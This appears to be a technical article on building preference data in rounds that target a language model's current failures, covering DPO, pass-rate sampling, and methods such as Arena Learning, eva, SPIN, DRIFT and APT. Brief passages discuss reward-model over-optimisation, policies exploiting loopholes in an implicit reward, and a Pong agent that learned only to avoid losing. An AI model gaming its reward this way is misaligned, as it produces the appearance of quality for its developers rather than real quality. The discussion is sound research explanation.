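# Building preference data in rounds that target a language model's current failures

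## Preference training, and the reasons for doing it in rounds

Preference optimisation trains a language model on comparisons between answers. Developers usually apply it late, after the model has learned to predict text from a very large corpus and, in most cases, has also gone through supervised fine-tuning, in which it imitates good answers. Each comparison, called a preference pair, consists of a prompt and two answers, one of which a judge has marked as better. The better answer is called the chosen answer and the other the rejected answer. The judge may be a person, another model, or an automatic checker such as a set of tests for a computer program. Comparisons are a practical form of data because, as Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) point out in *Direct Preference Optimization*, people often find it easier to judge which of two answers is better than to write a good answer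 themselves.

A developer can collect preference pairs once or in repeated rounds. In each round, the developer samples answers from the current model, has the judge label them, builds pairs, and trains the model. The next round starts with the newly trained model. Using rounds takes more work because the sampling and judging must be redone each time. The argument for doing this extra work is based on how training affects the model and its judge.

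### Reward models

The older route from pairs to a better model runs through a reward model. This is a second network, often a copy of the fine-tuned language model with an extra layer on top, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. To learn that number from comparisons, one needs an assumption about how scores turn into preferences. The usual choice is the Bradley–Terry model:

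$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the answers, $r$ is the score, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores. If the scores are equal, each answer wins half the time. A lead of 1 means that the higher-scoring answer wins about 73% of comparisons, and a lead of 3 about 95%. Training adjusts the network to make the labels in the dataset as probable as possible.

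The language model is then trained with reinforcement learning. It is called the policy because it defines a probability distribution over answers to a prompt. The policy generates answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. On its own, this would push the policy towards answers that the reward model overrates. The objective therefore subtracts a penalty for moving away from the reference model, a frozen copy of the language model from before reinforcement learning. The penalty is a coefficient $\beta$ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the policy's distribution differs from the reference model's. It keeps the policy near the kind of answers on which the reward model is accurate, and it stops the policy from collapsing onto a single high-scoring answer.

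### Direct preference optimisation

Rafailov and colleagues showed that one can do without the separate reward model. Their derivation of direct preference optimisation (DPO) starts from a known result. For any reward $r$, the policy that maximises reward minus penalty has an exact form:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

This is the reference model with the probability of each answer scaled up or down according to its reward. The term $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. It is a sum over every possible answer, so computing it is hopelessly expensive. But the equation also works backwards, giving the reward in terms of the policy: $r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$. Put this into the Bradley–Terry model and the awkward term disappears, because both answers in a pair share the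 same prompt and only the difference in their scores counts. What remains is the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}} \Big[ \log \sigma\big( \beta \log \rho(y_w) - \beta \log \rho(y_l) \big) \Big], \qquad \rho(y) = \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

$\mathcal{D}$ is the dataset of pairs, and $\mathbb{E}$ denotes the average over it. In each pair, $y_w$ is the chosen answer (w for winner) and $y_l$ is the rejected one. $\pi_\theta$ is the policy, where $\theta$ is the weights that training changes, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, whose weights are fixed. The fraction $\rho(y)$ compares an answer's current probability with its probability before training, and the loss uses it once for each answer in the pair. The loss falls when the chosen answer becomes more probable relative to the rejected one, and pairs that the policy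 still orders wrongly have the largest effect on the weights.

At the start of training, the policy equals the reference model, so both fractions are 1 and the loss on every pair is $\log 2$, about 0.69. If $\beta$ is 0.1 and training doubles the probability of the chosen answer and halves that of the rejected one, the loss on that pair drops only to about 0.63. To bring the implied preference up to 90%, the fraction for the chosen answer has to exceed the fraction for the rejected answer by a factor of $9^{1/\beta}$, which is 81 when $\beta$ is 0.5 and about 3.5 billion when $\beta$ is 0.1. Such a large factor is possible because the probability of an answer is a product over perhaps hundreds of words, so small changes at each word multiply up. A small $\beta$ thus lets the policy move further from the reference model than a large one does.

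In experiments with models of up to 6 billion parameters, Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO controlled the sentiment of text better than the standard reinforcement-learning method, and did as well or better on summarisation and single-turn dialogue. But according to *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025), when the network cannot represent the true reward, the result depends on how often each pair of answers appears in the dataset. In the paper's example with three possible answers, one mix of pairs leads DPO to the desired policy and another leads it to the opposite, even though both mixes have unlimited data and preferences that follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly. The choice of pairs therefore matters even when nothing is wrong with the labels.

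### Why a fixed set of pairs loses value

The original DPO recipe samples both answers of each pair from the reference model, so when training begins, the rejected answers are mistakes the model really makes. Answers sampled from the model about to train on them, or from a very recent version of it, are called on-policy data. The data become slightly less on-policy with every update. After enough training, the model may have stopped making the mistakes in the dataset and started making others that the dataset does not cover, and further passes only strengthen preferences the model already has. Many projects have this mismatch from the start, and to a greater degree, because they reuse public datasets whose answers came from another model. For that case, Rafailov and colleagues recommend first fitting the reference model to the chosen answers, which reduces the mismatch.

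Such a gap is an instance of distribution shift, a difference between the prompts or answers used in training and those that come later. It also affects the reward model, which learns from the answers of an early policy. As Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) explain in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, optimisation then changes the policy until the reward model has to score answers unlike any it learned from. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) argues that collecting more labels on the first policy's answers does not solve this. A reward model that cannot match human judgement everywhere will settle on the best fit for those answers, which is generally the wrong fit for a later policy. DPO has no separate reward model, but its implicit reward has the same problem. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a monograph on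 the theory of deep learning, notes that this implicit reward may have to extrapolate once the policy's answers use styles, lengths or loopholes that were rare in the preference pairs.

*Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) provides an early demonstration in video games. People compared short clips of an agent playing, and a reward predictor learned from their choices. In one variant, the researchers gathered all the comparisons at the start of training, and the predictor captured only part of what people wanted. On Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to very long volleys.

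A judge does not have to fail this way. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) tracked a judge used to train Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, for 100 steps, and compared its scores with an answer key on all 25,600 sampled answers. The average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the true accuracy throughout. This was a fairly easy test because the run was short, the model was small, and the answers could be checked against a key. Still, it means that one should measure whether a judge decays before assuming that it does.

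Collecting data in rounds helps with both problems. Fresh answers show what the current model gets wrong, and fresh labels give the reward model examples of the kind of answers it now has to score. Wolf and colleagues found that over-optimisation, in which the judge's score rises while true quality stalls or falls, shrank over successive rounds but did not disappear. If the judge is a reliable set of tests, there is no reward model to update, and the only reason for rounds is that the language model's mistakes change.

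### Pass rates and the failure boundary

Targeting a model's failures requires measuring them. One answer to a prompt is weak evidence, because a language model samples its answers at random and may fail on one attempt and succeed on the next. The pass rate is the share of sampled answers to a prompt that are correct or acceptable. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct, which is $1-(1-p)^k$ for a pass rate of $p$.

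Three programming problems from *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) serve as a running example. Codex, an early programming model from OpenAI, had a pass rate of 0.9 on adding one to every number in a list, 0.17 on summing the odd numbers in even positions, and 0.005 on decoding a string whose characters an earlier function had rotated in groups of three. The rest of the table is calculated from these pass rates.

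| Problem | Pass rate | Pass@8 | Pass@100 | Chance that 8 samples include both a right and a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List | 0.9 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 57% |
| Sum | 0.17 | 77% | over 99.9% | 77% |
| Decoding | 0.005 | 4% | 39% | 4% |

In practice, $p$ is unknown and must be estimated from $n$ samples, of which $c$ are correct. Substituting $c/n$ for $p$ gives a pass@k that is too low on average. Chen and colleagues therefore drew 200 samples per problem and computed $1 - \binom{n-c}{k}/\binom{n}{k}$, the share of all possible sets of $k$ of those samples that contain at least one correct answer.

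The last column of the table matters most for building pairs from a model's own answers, because each pair needs one right answer and one wrong one. *DIAG* (2026), a method for training models on mathematics, gives the chance of finding both among $K$ samples as $1 - p^K - (1-p)^K$, where $p$ is the pass rate. This chance is highest when $p$ is one half and zero when the model's answers are always right or always wrong. In the training runs of *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, 57% of the groups of eight answers were all right or all wrong and gave the policy almost no usable signal.

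Prompts with a pass rate between 0 and 1 make up the failure boundary. All three Codex problems meet this definition, but if a team draws only eight samples for the decoding problem, all eight will fail 96% of the time. The boundary a team finds therefore depends on how many samples it draws.

### Two procedures called a curriculum

Easy-to-hard ordering changes only the order in which a model trains on an existing set of pairs. Suppose a team has one pair for each of the three Codex problems and trains the model on the list pair, then the sum pair, then the decoding pair. If the model masters sums early, it still trains on the sum pair in its turn, with the same rejected answer.

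Curri-DPO (Pattnaik, Maheshwary and colleagues, 2024), described in *Enhancing Alignment using Curriculum Learning & Ranked Preferences*, applies such an ordering within each prompt. Four answers, ranked from R1 (best) to R4 (worst), yield three pairs. Training starts with R1 against R4, where the gap is widest, then moves to R1 against R3 and finally R1 against R2. After each stage, the newly trained model becomes the reference model. The paper calls these stages iterations, but they differ from rounds because every answer existed before training began. Two papers from 2026 also use a fixed set of pairs, though they let the model influence the order. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* places all pairs on one scale of difficulty that depends on the model. *Dual-Difficulty Curriculum Learning for Direct Preference Optimization*, by Li, Geng and colleagues, sorts pairs into a grid by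 the complexity of the prompt and the difference in quality between the answers, and in one version the model's progress determines the path through the grid.

A targeted round produces its pairs from the current model's failures. For the same three problems, the team samples eight answers each. Around seven of the list answers are right, so there is little left to teach. The sum problem yields one or two right answers and six or seven wrong ones, which provide useful pairs. The decoding problem most likely yields eight failures and no pair, unless the team adds a correct answer from another source, as *Socratic-Zero* (2025) does with a known solution. The team trains on the resulting pairs and samples again. If the pass rate is now 0.8 on sums and 0.1 on decoding, the chance that eight decoding answers include both a right and a wrong one has risen from 4% to 57%. Any new pair for the sum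 problem contains an error that the new model makes.

Some methods also generate new prompts. In *DIAG*, a teacher model receives a recent wrong answer to a prompt that the student sometimes got right, and writes a new question on the same topic at a similar difficulty. A failure on the sum problem might lead to a question about even numbers in odd positions. *G-Zero* (2026) uses a second model to propose prompts that expose the current weaknesses of the model in training, and freezes a new reference model at the start of each round. A team can also order the pairs within a targeted round, but a gain from better ordering does not show that fresh pairs are worth collecting.

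### Origins

Curriculum learning and hard-example mining are both older than today's language models. Bengio, Louradour and colleagues (2009), in *Curriculum Learning*, defined a curriculum as a sequence of training distributions that starts with easy examples and adds harder ones until it covers the full target. In one experiment, a network learned squares, circles and equilateral triangles before rectangles, ellipses and triangles in general, and it did best when the easy shapes took up half of the permitted training time. They also suggest that a learner concentrate on examples near the frontier of its abilities, which is close to the present idea of a failure boundary. Hard-example mining trains directly on the model's errors. Shrivastava, Gupta and Girshick (2016), in *Training Region-based Object Detectors with Online Hard Example Mining*, trace it to work on face detection by Sung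 and Poggio in the mid-1990s. Images contain far more background than faces, so Sung and Poggio collected the background patches that set off false alarms, added them to the training set, retrained the detector, and looked for new false alarms.

Unlike a face detector, which has no effect on the pictures it is given, a program that steers a car affects which situations it meets next. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) addresses the problem this creates for a program that imitates an expert driver. After a small error, the program can reach a situation the expert never met, where it has no examples to follow and is more likely to err again. If it errs with probability $\epsilon$ in the situations the expert meets, its mistakes over $T$ steps can grow as $T^2\epsilon$. For 100 steps and an error rate of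 1%, the worst case is 100 mistakes, compared with one if mistakes grew in proportion to $T$. In the paper's algorithm, DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), the current program drives, the expert labels the situations it reaches with the right action, and the program is retrained on these examples and all the earlier data. Under suitable conditions, mistakes then grow roughly in proportion to $T$. A language model resembles the steering program because each word it produces depends on the words it has already written. But DAgger relies on an expert who can supply the right action in every situation, whereas the judge in preference training may know only which of two flawed answers is less bad.

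## Finding the prompts the current model gets wrong

A targeted round begins with a failure set, the prompts on which the judge found that the current model failed. The set depends on the kind of judge and on how many answers the team samples for each prompt. In both choices, a team can spend less if it is willing to miss more failures.

### Ways to detect a failure

| Detector | Main cost | Failures it tends to miss or misjudge |
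|---|---|---|
| Repeated sampling with an automatic checker | Several answers per prompt | Anything without a checkable result |
| Mean score from a reward model | Several answers per prompt, each cheap to score | Prompts of a type that the reward model scores high or low throughout |
| Grade from an evaluator model | One call to a large model per answer | Errors that the evaluator would make too |
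| Comparisons lost to other models | Answers from the other models, plus the judging | Errors that the other models share |
| Complaints from users | Waiting for them and sorting them | Errors that users do not notice or do not report |

An automatic checker gives the clearest signal, because it compares an answer with a known result or runs tests on it. It suits mathematics and programming far better than advice or essays, and a mistake in the answer key makes a good model appear to fail. Where no key exists, a team can sample several answers and treat the most common one as correct. Chen, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Questioning Language Models*, used this kind of majority vote to train a model of 3 billion parameters and raised its accuracy on three-digit multiplication from 79% to 95%. However, the vote hides the most consistent errors, because a model that makes the same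 mistake nearly every time will appear to succeed.

A reward model can score answers of any kind, and some teams rank prompts by the mean score of the sampled answers. But Bradley–Terry training only determines the differences in score between answers to the same prompt. Adding 5 points to the score of every answer to one prompt would not change any predicted preference. A score of 2 for a poem therefore may not mean the same as a score of 2 for a proof, and a low mean may reflect the type of prompt more than the quality of the answers.

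An evaluator model grades an answer, often with reasons that help the team see what went wrong. Each grade requires a call to a model that is usually larger than the one in training. The evaluator can also compare the answer with one from another model, which gives it a reference point. If the other answer is better, the team can use it in a preference pair. But the comparison only ranks the two answers, so it can flag an adequate answer that lost to an excellent one and miss a poor answer that beat a worse one.

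Complaints come from real use, so they can reveal problems that nobody thought to test. They are also a skewed sample, since users are more likely to notice a program that crashes than a plausible but wrong date. Each complaint concerns a single answer, so the team still has to sample more answers to the same prompt to find out whether the failure is common. Even where people vote on answers systematically, the data arrive slowly. In *Arena Learning*, Luo, Sun and colleagues (2024) estimate that Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors choose between the answers of two models, needed about a year to collect a million comparisons, and that simulating a million takes nine days on 16 graphics processors.

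### How many samples a prompt needs

A prompt with pass rate $p$ can yield a pair only if its $k$ samples include both a right and a wrong answer. The chance of this, given earlier, is:

$$q_k(p) = 1 - p^k - (1-p)^k$$

| Pass rate | $k=8$ | $k=16$ | $k=64$ | Average number of samples until both kinds have appeared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.99 | over 0.99 | over 0.99 | 3 |
| 0.05 | 0.34 | 0.56 | 0.96 | 20 |
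| 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.47 | 100 |

The last column uses a formula from *Knapsack RL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which gives the average number of samples needed to see both a pass and a failure as $1/p + 1/(1-p) - 1$, where $p$ is the pass rate. The average is 200 for the Codex decoding problem, which has a pass rate of 0.005. A team that wants a 90% chance of seeing both needs more samples than the average, about 230 at a pass rate of 0.01.

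Suppose a team has 1,000 prompts and draws eight answers for each. If every pass rate is 0.5, about 992 prompts will have both correct and incorrect answers, but if every pass rate is 0.01, only about 77 will. Changing the group size does not get around this. *Self-Retrospection Distillation* (2026) proves that for groups of any fixed size, getting one group with mixed outcomes from a prompt with pass rate $p$ takes on average at least $1/p$ samples if the prompt is hard and $1/(1-p)$ if it is easy. A prompt that the model gets right 99% of the time therefore needs as many samples as one that it gets wrong 99% of the time.

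Both extremes occur in a single training run. *Knapsack RL* followed the mathematics model Qwen2.5-Math-7B through reinforcement learning with eight samples per prompt. Here too, the model learns nothing from a prompt when its samples are all correct or all wrong. Early in training, the share of prompts with all wrong answers peaked near 95%. Late in training, the share with all correct answers had risen to 40%, while about 20% still had all wrong answers.

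Drawing the same number of samples for every prompt is therefore wasteful, and several methods distribute the same total unevenly. *Where to Spend Rollouts* (2026) draws a few answers for every prompt and uses the results to estimate where further samples are most likely to produce a correct answer. *Knapsack RL* uses success rates from the previous pass through the data. It weighs the chance that a prompt's samples will include both correct and incorrect answers against an estimate of how much the model would learn from them. That estimate is highest at a pass rate of one third. Some hard problems receive as many as 93 samples. In experiments with models of 1 to 7 billion parameters, this method improved scores on mathematics tests by 2 to 4 points on average. Equal allocation would have needed about twice the computing power to match that.

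The methods differ in how they handle prompts that the model never seems to solve. *SERA* (2026) ranks prompts by their estimated chance of producing a mixed group and gives the lowest-ranked ones no samples. Li, Chen and colleagues object to dropping such prompts because much of the learning happens when failures turn into successes. *REIN* (2026) also points out that a run of failures is weak evidence of a zero pass rate. At the 95% confidence level, the pass rate could still be as high as 31% after eight failures in eight attempts, 17% after 16 failures in 16, and 4.6% after 64 in 64. *REIN* does not treat even 64 failures as proof that the model lacks the knowledge.

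Estimates from a few successes are rough as well. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) took 50 problems from MATH, a standard set of competition problems, on which a small model had given exactly one right answer in eight. With 128 samples per problem, 24 of the 50 had a pass rate below one in eight. A sensible compromise is to draw few samples for apparently unsolvable prompts in the current round, then try them again after the next round, when their pass rates may have risen. If they keep failing, someone should check the prompt and its answer key before the team draws hundreds more samples.

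### Arena Learning: failures as lost comparisons

Most conversations have no reference answer to check a model's response against. Arena Learning, from researchers at Microsoft and Tsinghua University, finds a model's failures in such conversations by simulating Chatbot Arena with a language model as the judge. Luo and colleagues used it to train WizardLM-β, one version of which was based on Mistral-7B. WizardLM-β's opponents were Command R+, Qwen1.5-72B-Chat and OpenChat-3.5. Given a conversation and two models' answers, the judge, Llama3-70B-Instruct, scored each answer from 1 to 10 and explained the scores. Since such judges can favour whichever answer comes first, it judged every pair twice, once in each order.

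The researchers filtered a collection of public instructions down to 276,000, removing those that closely resembled the test questions, and split them at random into nine parts of about 30,000. An initial version of the model learned from 10,000 other conversations. Each of the three rounds then used three new parts, one for each stage of training:

1. On the first part, the current model competed against the others. Where it lost by a sufficient margin, the winning answer became a target for supervised fine-tuning.
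2. The fine-tuned model competed on the second part. The winning and losing answers became chosen and rejected answers for DPO.
3. The model from the DPO stage competed on the third part. The resulting pairs trained a reward model, which then guided reinforcement learning.

The model from the third stage entered the next round's comparisons. Every stage used fresh prompts, so a model was never compared on prompts it had already trained on. The fine-tuning and DPO stages added the new data to the data selected in earlier rounds.

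Some of the preference pairs did not record a failure by WizardLM-β, because the opponents also competed among themselves and WizardLM-β sometimes won. Its answers made up about 6% of the chosen answers in the first round and 14% in the third.

| | Prompts kept for fine-tuning | WizardArena Elo | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled | Average on four tests with answer keys |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
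| Start | – | 871 | 5.2 | 8.2% | 57.8 |
| Round 1 | 14,600 | 1214 | 19.8 | 25.1% | 65.2 |
| Round 2 | 11,300 | 1246 | 26.3 | 29.9% | 66.8 |
| Round 3 | 7,800 | 1274 | 31.5 | 34.2% | 68.1 |

WizardArena is the researchers' own test of 2,000 prompts. Its scores are Elo ratings, which come from chess, and only the difference between two ratings matters. Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.0 are public tests in which a language model compares answers. The length-controlled win rate is the share of comparisons a model wins after a statistical correction for answer length.

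The number of prompts kept for fine-tuning fell by almost half, even though the margin required for a loss dropped from 3 points in the first round to 1 in later rounds. The average difficulty rating of the remaining prompts rose from 5.8 to 7.4, and a growing share of them concerned mathematics, reasoning and programming. These changes are expected if the model is learning from the prompts it gets wrong.

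The WizardArena results warrant some caution because the same judge selected the training data and scored the test, and the researchers also used the test to choose which model to carry into the next round. But the model also improved on the tests with answer keys, so it did more than learn the judge's preferences.

It is harder to say how much of the improvement came from targeting failures. Of the 343 Elo points gained in the first round, 246 came from fine-tuning on the stronger models' answers, before DPO began. In a separate comparison at this stage, 10,000 examples chosen through lost comparisons led to a rating of 1108, while 10,000 chosen at random led to 1072. A 36-point lead corresponds to winning about 55% of the time, so selection helped, but by much less than the full first-round gain might suggest. The later rounds gained 32 and 28 points, but they added new prompts as well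 as a new search for failures, so the search may not explain all of those gains.

### eva: new prompts from informative ones

Arena Learning can only find failures on prompts that someone has already collected. *Scalable Reinforcement Post-Training Beyond Static Human Prompts* (Ye, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) introduces eva, a method in which the prompts change with the model. In eva, a creator supplies prompts to a solver, which is the policy in training.

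For each prompt $x$, the solver generates several answers $y_i$ and a reward model scores them. The standard version for DPO measures how informative the prompt is by the gap between the best and worst scores:

$$\text{info}(x) = \max_i r(x, y_i) - \min_i r(x, y_i)$$

If scores could only be 0 or 1, this gap would be 1 when the group contained both right and wrong answers and 0 otherwise. The gap extends this idea of a mixed outcome to tasks where quality comes in degrees. A prompt scores low when its answers are all equally good or all equally bad. Taking a difference also cancels any constant that the reward model adds to the score of every answer to a prompt, which ranking by mean score cannot do. The gap is still sensitive to noise, because one badly misjudged answer can make it large.

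In the main DPO experiments, the solver was Gemma-2-9B-it, a Google model with 9 billion parameters, and it first trained on 10,000 prompts from the public dataset UltraFeedback. The creator then sampled a quarter of these prompts, favoring the more informative ones, and had a language model rewrite them repeatedly. Some rewrites added constraints or reasoning steps, and others moved to a related topic. The next training set was 80% rewritten prompts and 20% originals. The solver gave six answers to each prompt, and the best and worst formed the preference pair.

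The first round of ordinary DPO raised the win rate on Arena-Hard from 41.3% to 51.6%. Ye and colleagues then compared several ways to choose prompts for the second round:

| Prompts for the second round | Arena-Hard win rate |
|---|---|
| Informative prompts from the existing pool, not rewritten | 55.3–56.1% |
| Rewrites, favouring prompts with a low mean reward | 56.7% |
| Rewrites of prompts chosen without regard to reward | 57.5% |
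| New prompts from UltraFeedback, mostly written by people | 59.8% |
| Rewrites, favouring prompts with a large reward gap (eva) | 60.1% |

Arena-Hard has 500 prompts, so a win rate near 60% has a sampling error of roughly two points. Differences of a point or less in the table mean little. The 4 to 5 point advantage of eva over selection from the fixed pool is more convincing. However, the fixed-pool versions trained only on the selected prompts, so part of the difference may come from the greater number and variety of eva's rewritten prompts. Favouring prompts with a low mean reward was no better than ignoring the reward, which fits the problem with comparing scores across prompts.

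Results on the other tests were less favourable. On AlpacaEval, the ordinary win rate rose from 51.7% to 55.5% in the eva round, but the length-controlled rate, which corrects for the advantage of longer answers, rose only from 55.0% to 55.4%. Longer answers may also explain some of the gain on Arena-Hard, where the average answer grew from 651 to 733 in the paper's measure of length. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems with an answer key, stayed at about 24%, even though the creator's prompts had shifted towards mathematics and programming. After a third round, the Arena-Hard score was 62.0% with eva and 61.2% with new UltraFeedback prompts. A fourth round with eva reached only 62.2%.

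These results support eva as a substitute for collecting more prompts, but they are weaker evidence that it finds and repairs particular failures. *Self-Questioning Language Models* makes the search more direct by training the model that writes the questions. This model earns a reward only if the solver's answers are neither all the same nor all different. For programming, it earns the reward if the solver's program passes some of the tests but not all.

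### What sampling cannot reveal

All the methods that sample from the current policy can miss answers it rarely produces. If a model gives a dangerous answer to some prompt once in 10,000 attempts, eight samples will contain that answer less than 0.1% of the time, but a service that receives the prompt a million times would give it about 100 times. A model may also give mediocre answers nearly every time because it almost never uses a much better approach. The judge then sees eight similar answers and has no evidence that anything is wrong.

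Repeating the rounds does not necessarily help, because each one samples from a policy that learned from the last. Nan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization*, prove this for a worst case. They study INPO, a method that trains in rounds towards a policy that no other policy beats on average. In a problem constructed for the proof, with $n$ samples per round over $T$ rounds, INPO remains a fixed distance from the best policy with probability at least $1-\delta$ as long as

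$$4n(T+1) \le \delta\, e^{1/(4\beta)}$$

Here $\beta$ is again the strength of the penalty for moving away from the reference model. For $\beta = 0.01$ and $\delta = 0.05$, even 900 million samples would not be enough, but for $\beta = 0.1$ the theorem rules nothing out. The danger is therefore greatest when the penalty is weak and the best policy may lie far from the reference model.

Exploration methods are designed to produce answers that ordinary sampling rarely would. *Exploratory Preference Optimization* (2024), or XPO, does this with a small change to DPO. As Nan and colleagues describe it, each pair consists of one answer from the current policy and one from the reference model, and an extra term in the loss lowers the probability of the reference model's answers. This shifts probability towards less familiar answers, so later rounds are more likely to sample them and the judge can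 then label them. Under the assumptions of XPO's proof, the number of samples it needs does not grow exponentially as the penalty weakens.

A bonus meant to encourage unfamiliar answers does not always do so. In *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF*, Li, Oh and Li (2025) analyse a family of methods that add such a bonus when training the reward model. They prove that, with the usual Kullback–Leibler penalty, the bonus leaves the resulting policies unchanged. With several other penalties, it favours answers that the reference model already gives often. Their alternative makes the bonus depend directly on the reference model's probabilities, so that it encourages rare answers more, and they report better results than with ordinary sampling.

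Nan and colleagues instead propose using a second policy, the explorer, to generate answers for comparison. It searches for answers on which the current policy could still be badly wrong given the comparisons collected so far. That search requires too much computation for a large model, so their practical version, DENPO, approximates it. They tested DENPO on Llama-3-8B-Instruct in three rounds of 20,000 prompts, with three training runs for each setting. The best DENPO setting averaged 55.1% on Arena-Hard, compared with 50.8% for the best INPO setting and 45.3% for XPO.

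Exploration may not have produced this lead. At the default step size, which controls how far the policy moves in each update, DENPO and INPO were practically equal, at 50.7% and 50.8%. DENPO led only at larger step sizes, where INPO got worse, falling to 17.7% at the largest. DENPO also includes a term that keeps each new policy close to the previous one, and that term alone might explain its stability. A more direct test of exploration would use prompts with known but very rare good answers and count how many rounds each method needs to find them.

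## Turning failures into preference pairs

A failure set contains the prompts the current model gets wrong, but training needs two answers to each prompt. The failed answer can serve as the rejected one, though it goes out of date as the model changes. The better answer has to come from somewhere else. Methods differ mainly in which of the two answers they replace each round.

| New in each round | What the team needs | When the signal runs out |
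|---|---|---|
| Rejected answers | A good reference answer to every prompt | The model's answers become as good as the references |
| Chosen answers | A record of bad answers | The model no longer gives answers like the recorded ones |
| Both | A judge that can sort the model's answers | All answers to a prompt are right, or all are wrong |

### Which side of the pair to renew

*Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2024) introduced SPIN, which replaces only the rejected answers in each round. The chosen answers come from an existing dataset for supervised fine-tuning. In each round the current model answers the same prompts, and all its answers are used as the rejected ones. The method needs no judge, because it assumes that the dataset's answer is always better. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the average score on six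 public tests rose from 58.1 to 63.2 over four rounds, with about half of that gain in the first round.

If the model learns to answer exactly as the dataset does, the training signal disappears. For any two answers A and B, pairs that rank A above B are then as common as pairs that rank B above A, so their updates cancel. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *DRIFT*, prove an upper limit on the average update in this case, which is zero if the reference model is a copy of the policy.

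A more practical danger is that once the model writes better answers than its references, SPIN will label the better answer as rejected. Wang and colleagues ran SPIN on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with chosen answers from UltraFeedback. The model's score on WildBench, a test built from difficult user requests, fell from 48.7 to 35.1 after one round and 25.9 after two. The score probably fell because the model was already better than many of the references, though SPIN was only a baseline here and might have done better with more tuning.

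DRIFT keeps the rejected answers fixed and regenerates the chosen ones. Its main dataset, WildFeedback, consists of conversations between people and ChatGPT in which GPT-4 marked signs of satisfaction or dissatisfaction. Dissatisfaction appeared in 12% of the conversations and satisfaction in 5%, so bad answers are easier to collect than good ones. The reply that drew the complaint becomes the rejected answer. For the chosen answer, the current policy writes a new reply after seeing the complaint and an instruction to improve, but nobody checks that the new reply is better.

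Two rounds on the full dataset raised the same Qwen model's WildBench score from 48.7 to 51.7. In a five-round run, the score peaked at 52.5 in the fourth round and fell to 51.2 in the fifth. However, the complaints were about ChatGPT's replies, so they record real failures that Qwen may not share. A company with its own chatbot could avoid this mismatch by using complaints about its current model.

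Wang and colleagues also compared DRIFT with a method that drew both answers from the current policy. That method ended at 46.2, well below DRIFT. But on this dataset, it treated the answer written with the complaint in view as the chosen one, without using a judge. When neither method showed the policy the complaint, the gap after two rounds shrank from 5.5 points to 1.4. Keeping recorded failures therefore probably helps less than the main result suggests.

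With a reliable judge, both answers in a preference pair can come from the current model. Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024) do this in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*. The model writes several solutions to each problem with a known answer. Correct solutions become the chosen answers and incorrect ones the rejected answers. Llama-2-70B-Chat's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 55.6% to 73.1%, 78.0% and 81.1% over the first three rounds, then only to 81.6% in the fourth. eva and Arena Learning also collect new chosen and rejected answers each round.

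Many problems have no answer key, so Jiao, Guo and colleagues (2024) create substitutes in *Preference Optimization for Reasoning with Pseudo Feedback*. For a programming problem, one language model proposes inputs, and a strong model or the policy itself writes many programs. They run all the programs on each input and treat the most common output as correct. Some of these tests will be wrong, so a chosen program only has to pass a set share of them and pass more of them than the rejected program by a set margin. For a mathematics problem, the substitute is a strong model's answer or the policy's most common answer. Using the strong model's feedback first and the policy's own afterwards worked better than the reverse. This approach raised Mathstral-7B's accuracy on MATH from 58.3% to 68.6%.

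The judge can also use an indirect result. In *Supplement Generation Training for Enhancing Agentic Task Performance* by Cho, Bonadiman and colleagues (2026), a 1.7-billion-parameter model writes hints for a larger model. A hint counts as chosen if the larger model then solves the task, and as rejected if the larger model fails. After five rounds, the average relative improvement was 21%. More than half of that came from one combination of model and test, where accuracy rose from 2.5% to 5.3%, so the typical improvement was much smaller.

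### APT, from evaluator scores to training

When the current model never solves a problem, its own samples supply no chosen answer. *APT* by Rao, Lin and colleagues (2025) avoids this by using reference answers, as SPIN does, but adds an evaluator to find the failures. The starting model has already gone through supervised fine-tuning on a mixture of datasets. For mathematics, a round works as follows:

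1. The current model answers about 7,000 GSM8K problems and 52,000 general instructions from a dataset called Alpaca.
2. Prometheus 2-7B, an evaluator model, compares each answer with the reference and gives it a score from 1 to 5. Answers that score below 4 are "bad cases", and there were about 42,000 of them.
3. A tagging model assigns topics, such as mathematics or programming, to the bad cases and to a large pool of public instruction data. A second model turns each prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. For each topic, APT averages the embeddings of the bad cases and retrieves the prompts in the pool that are closest to the average. It retrieves as many prompts as there are bad cases.
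4. The current model answers the retrieved prompts too. In all 84,000 pairs, the reference answer is chosen and the model's answer is rejected.
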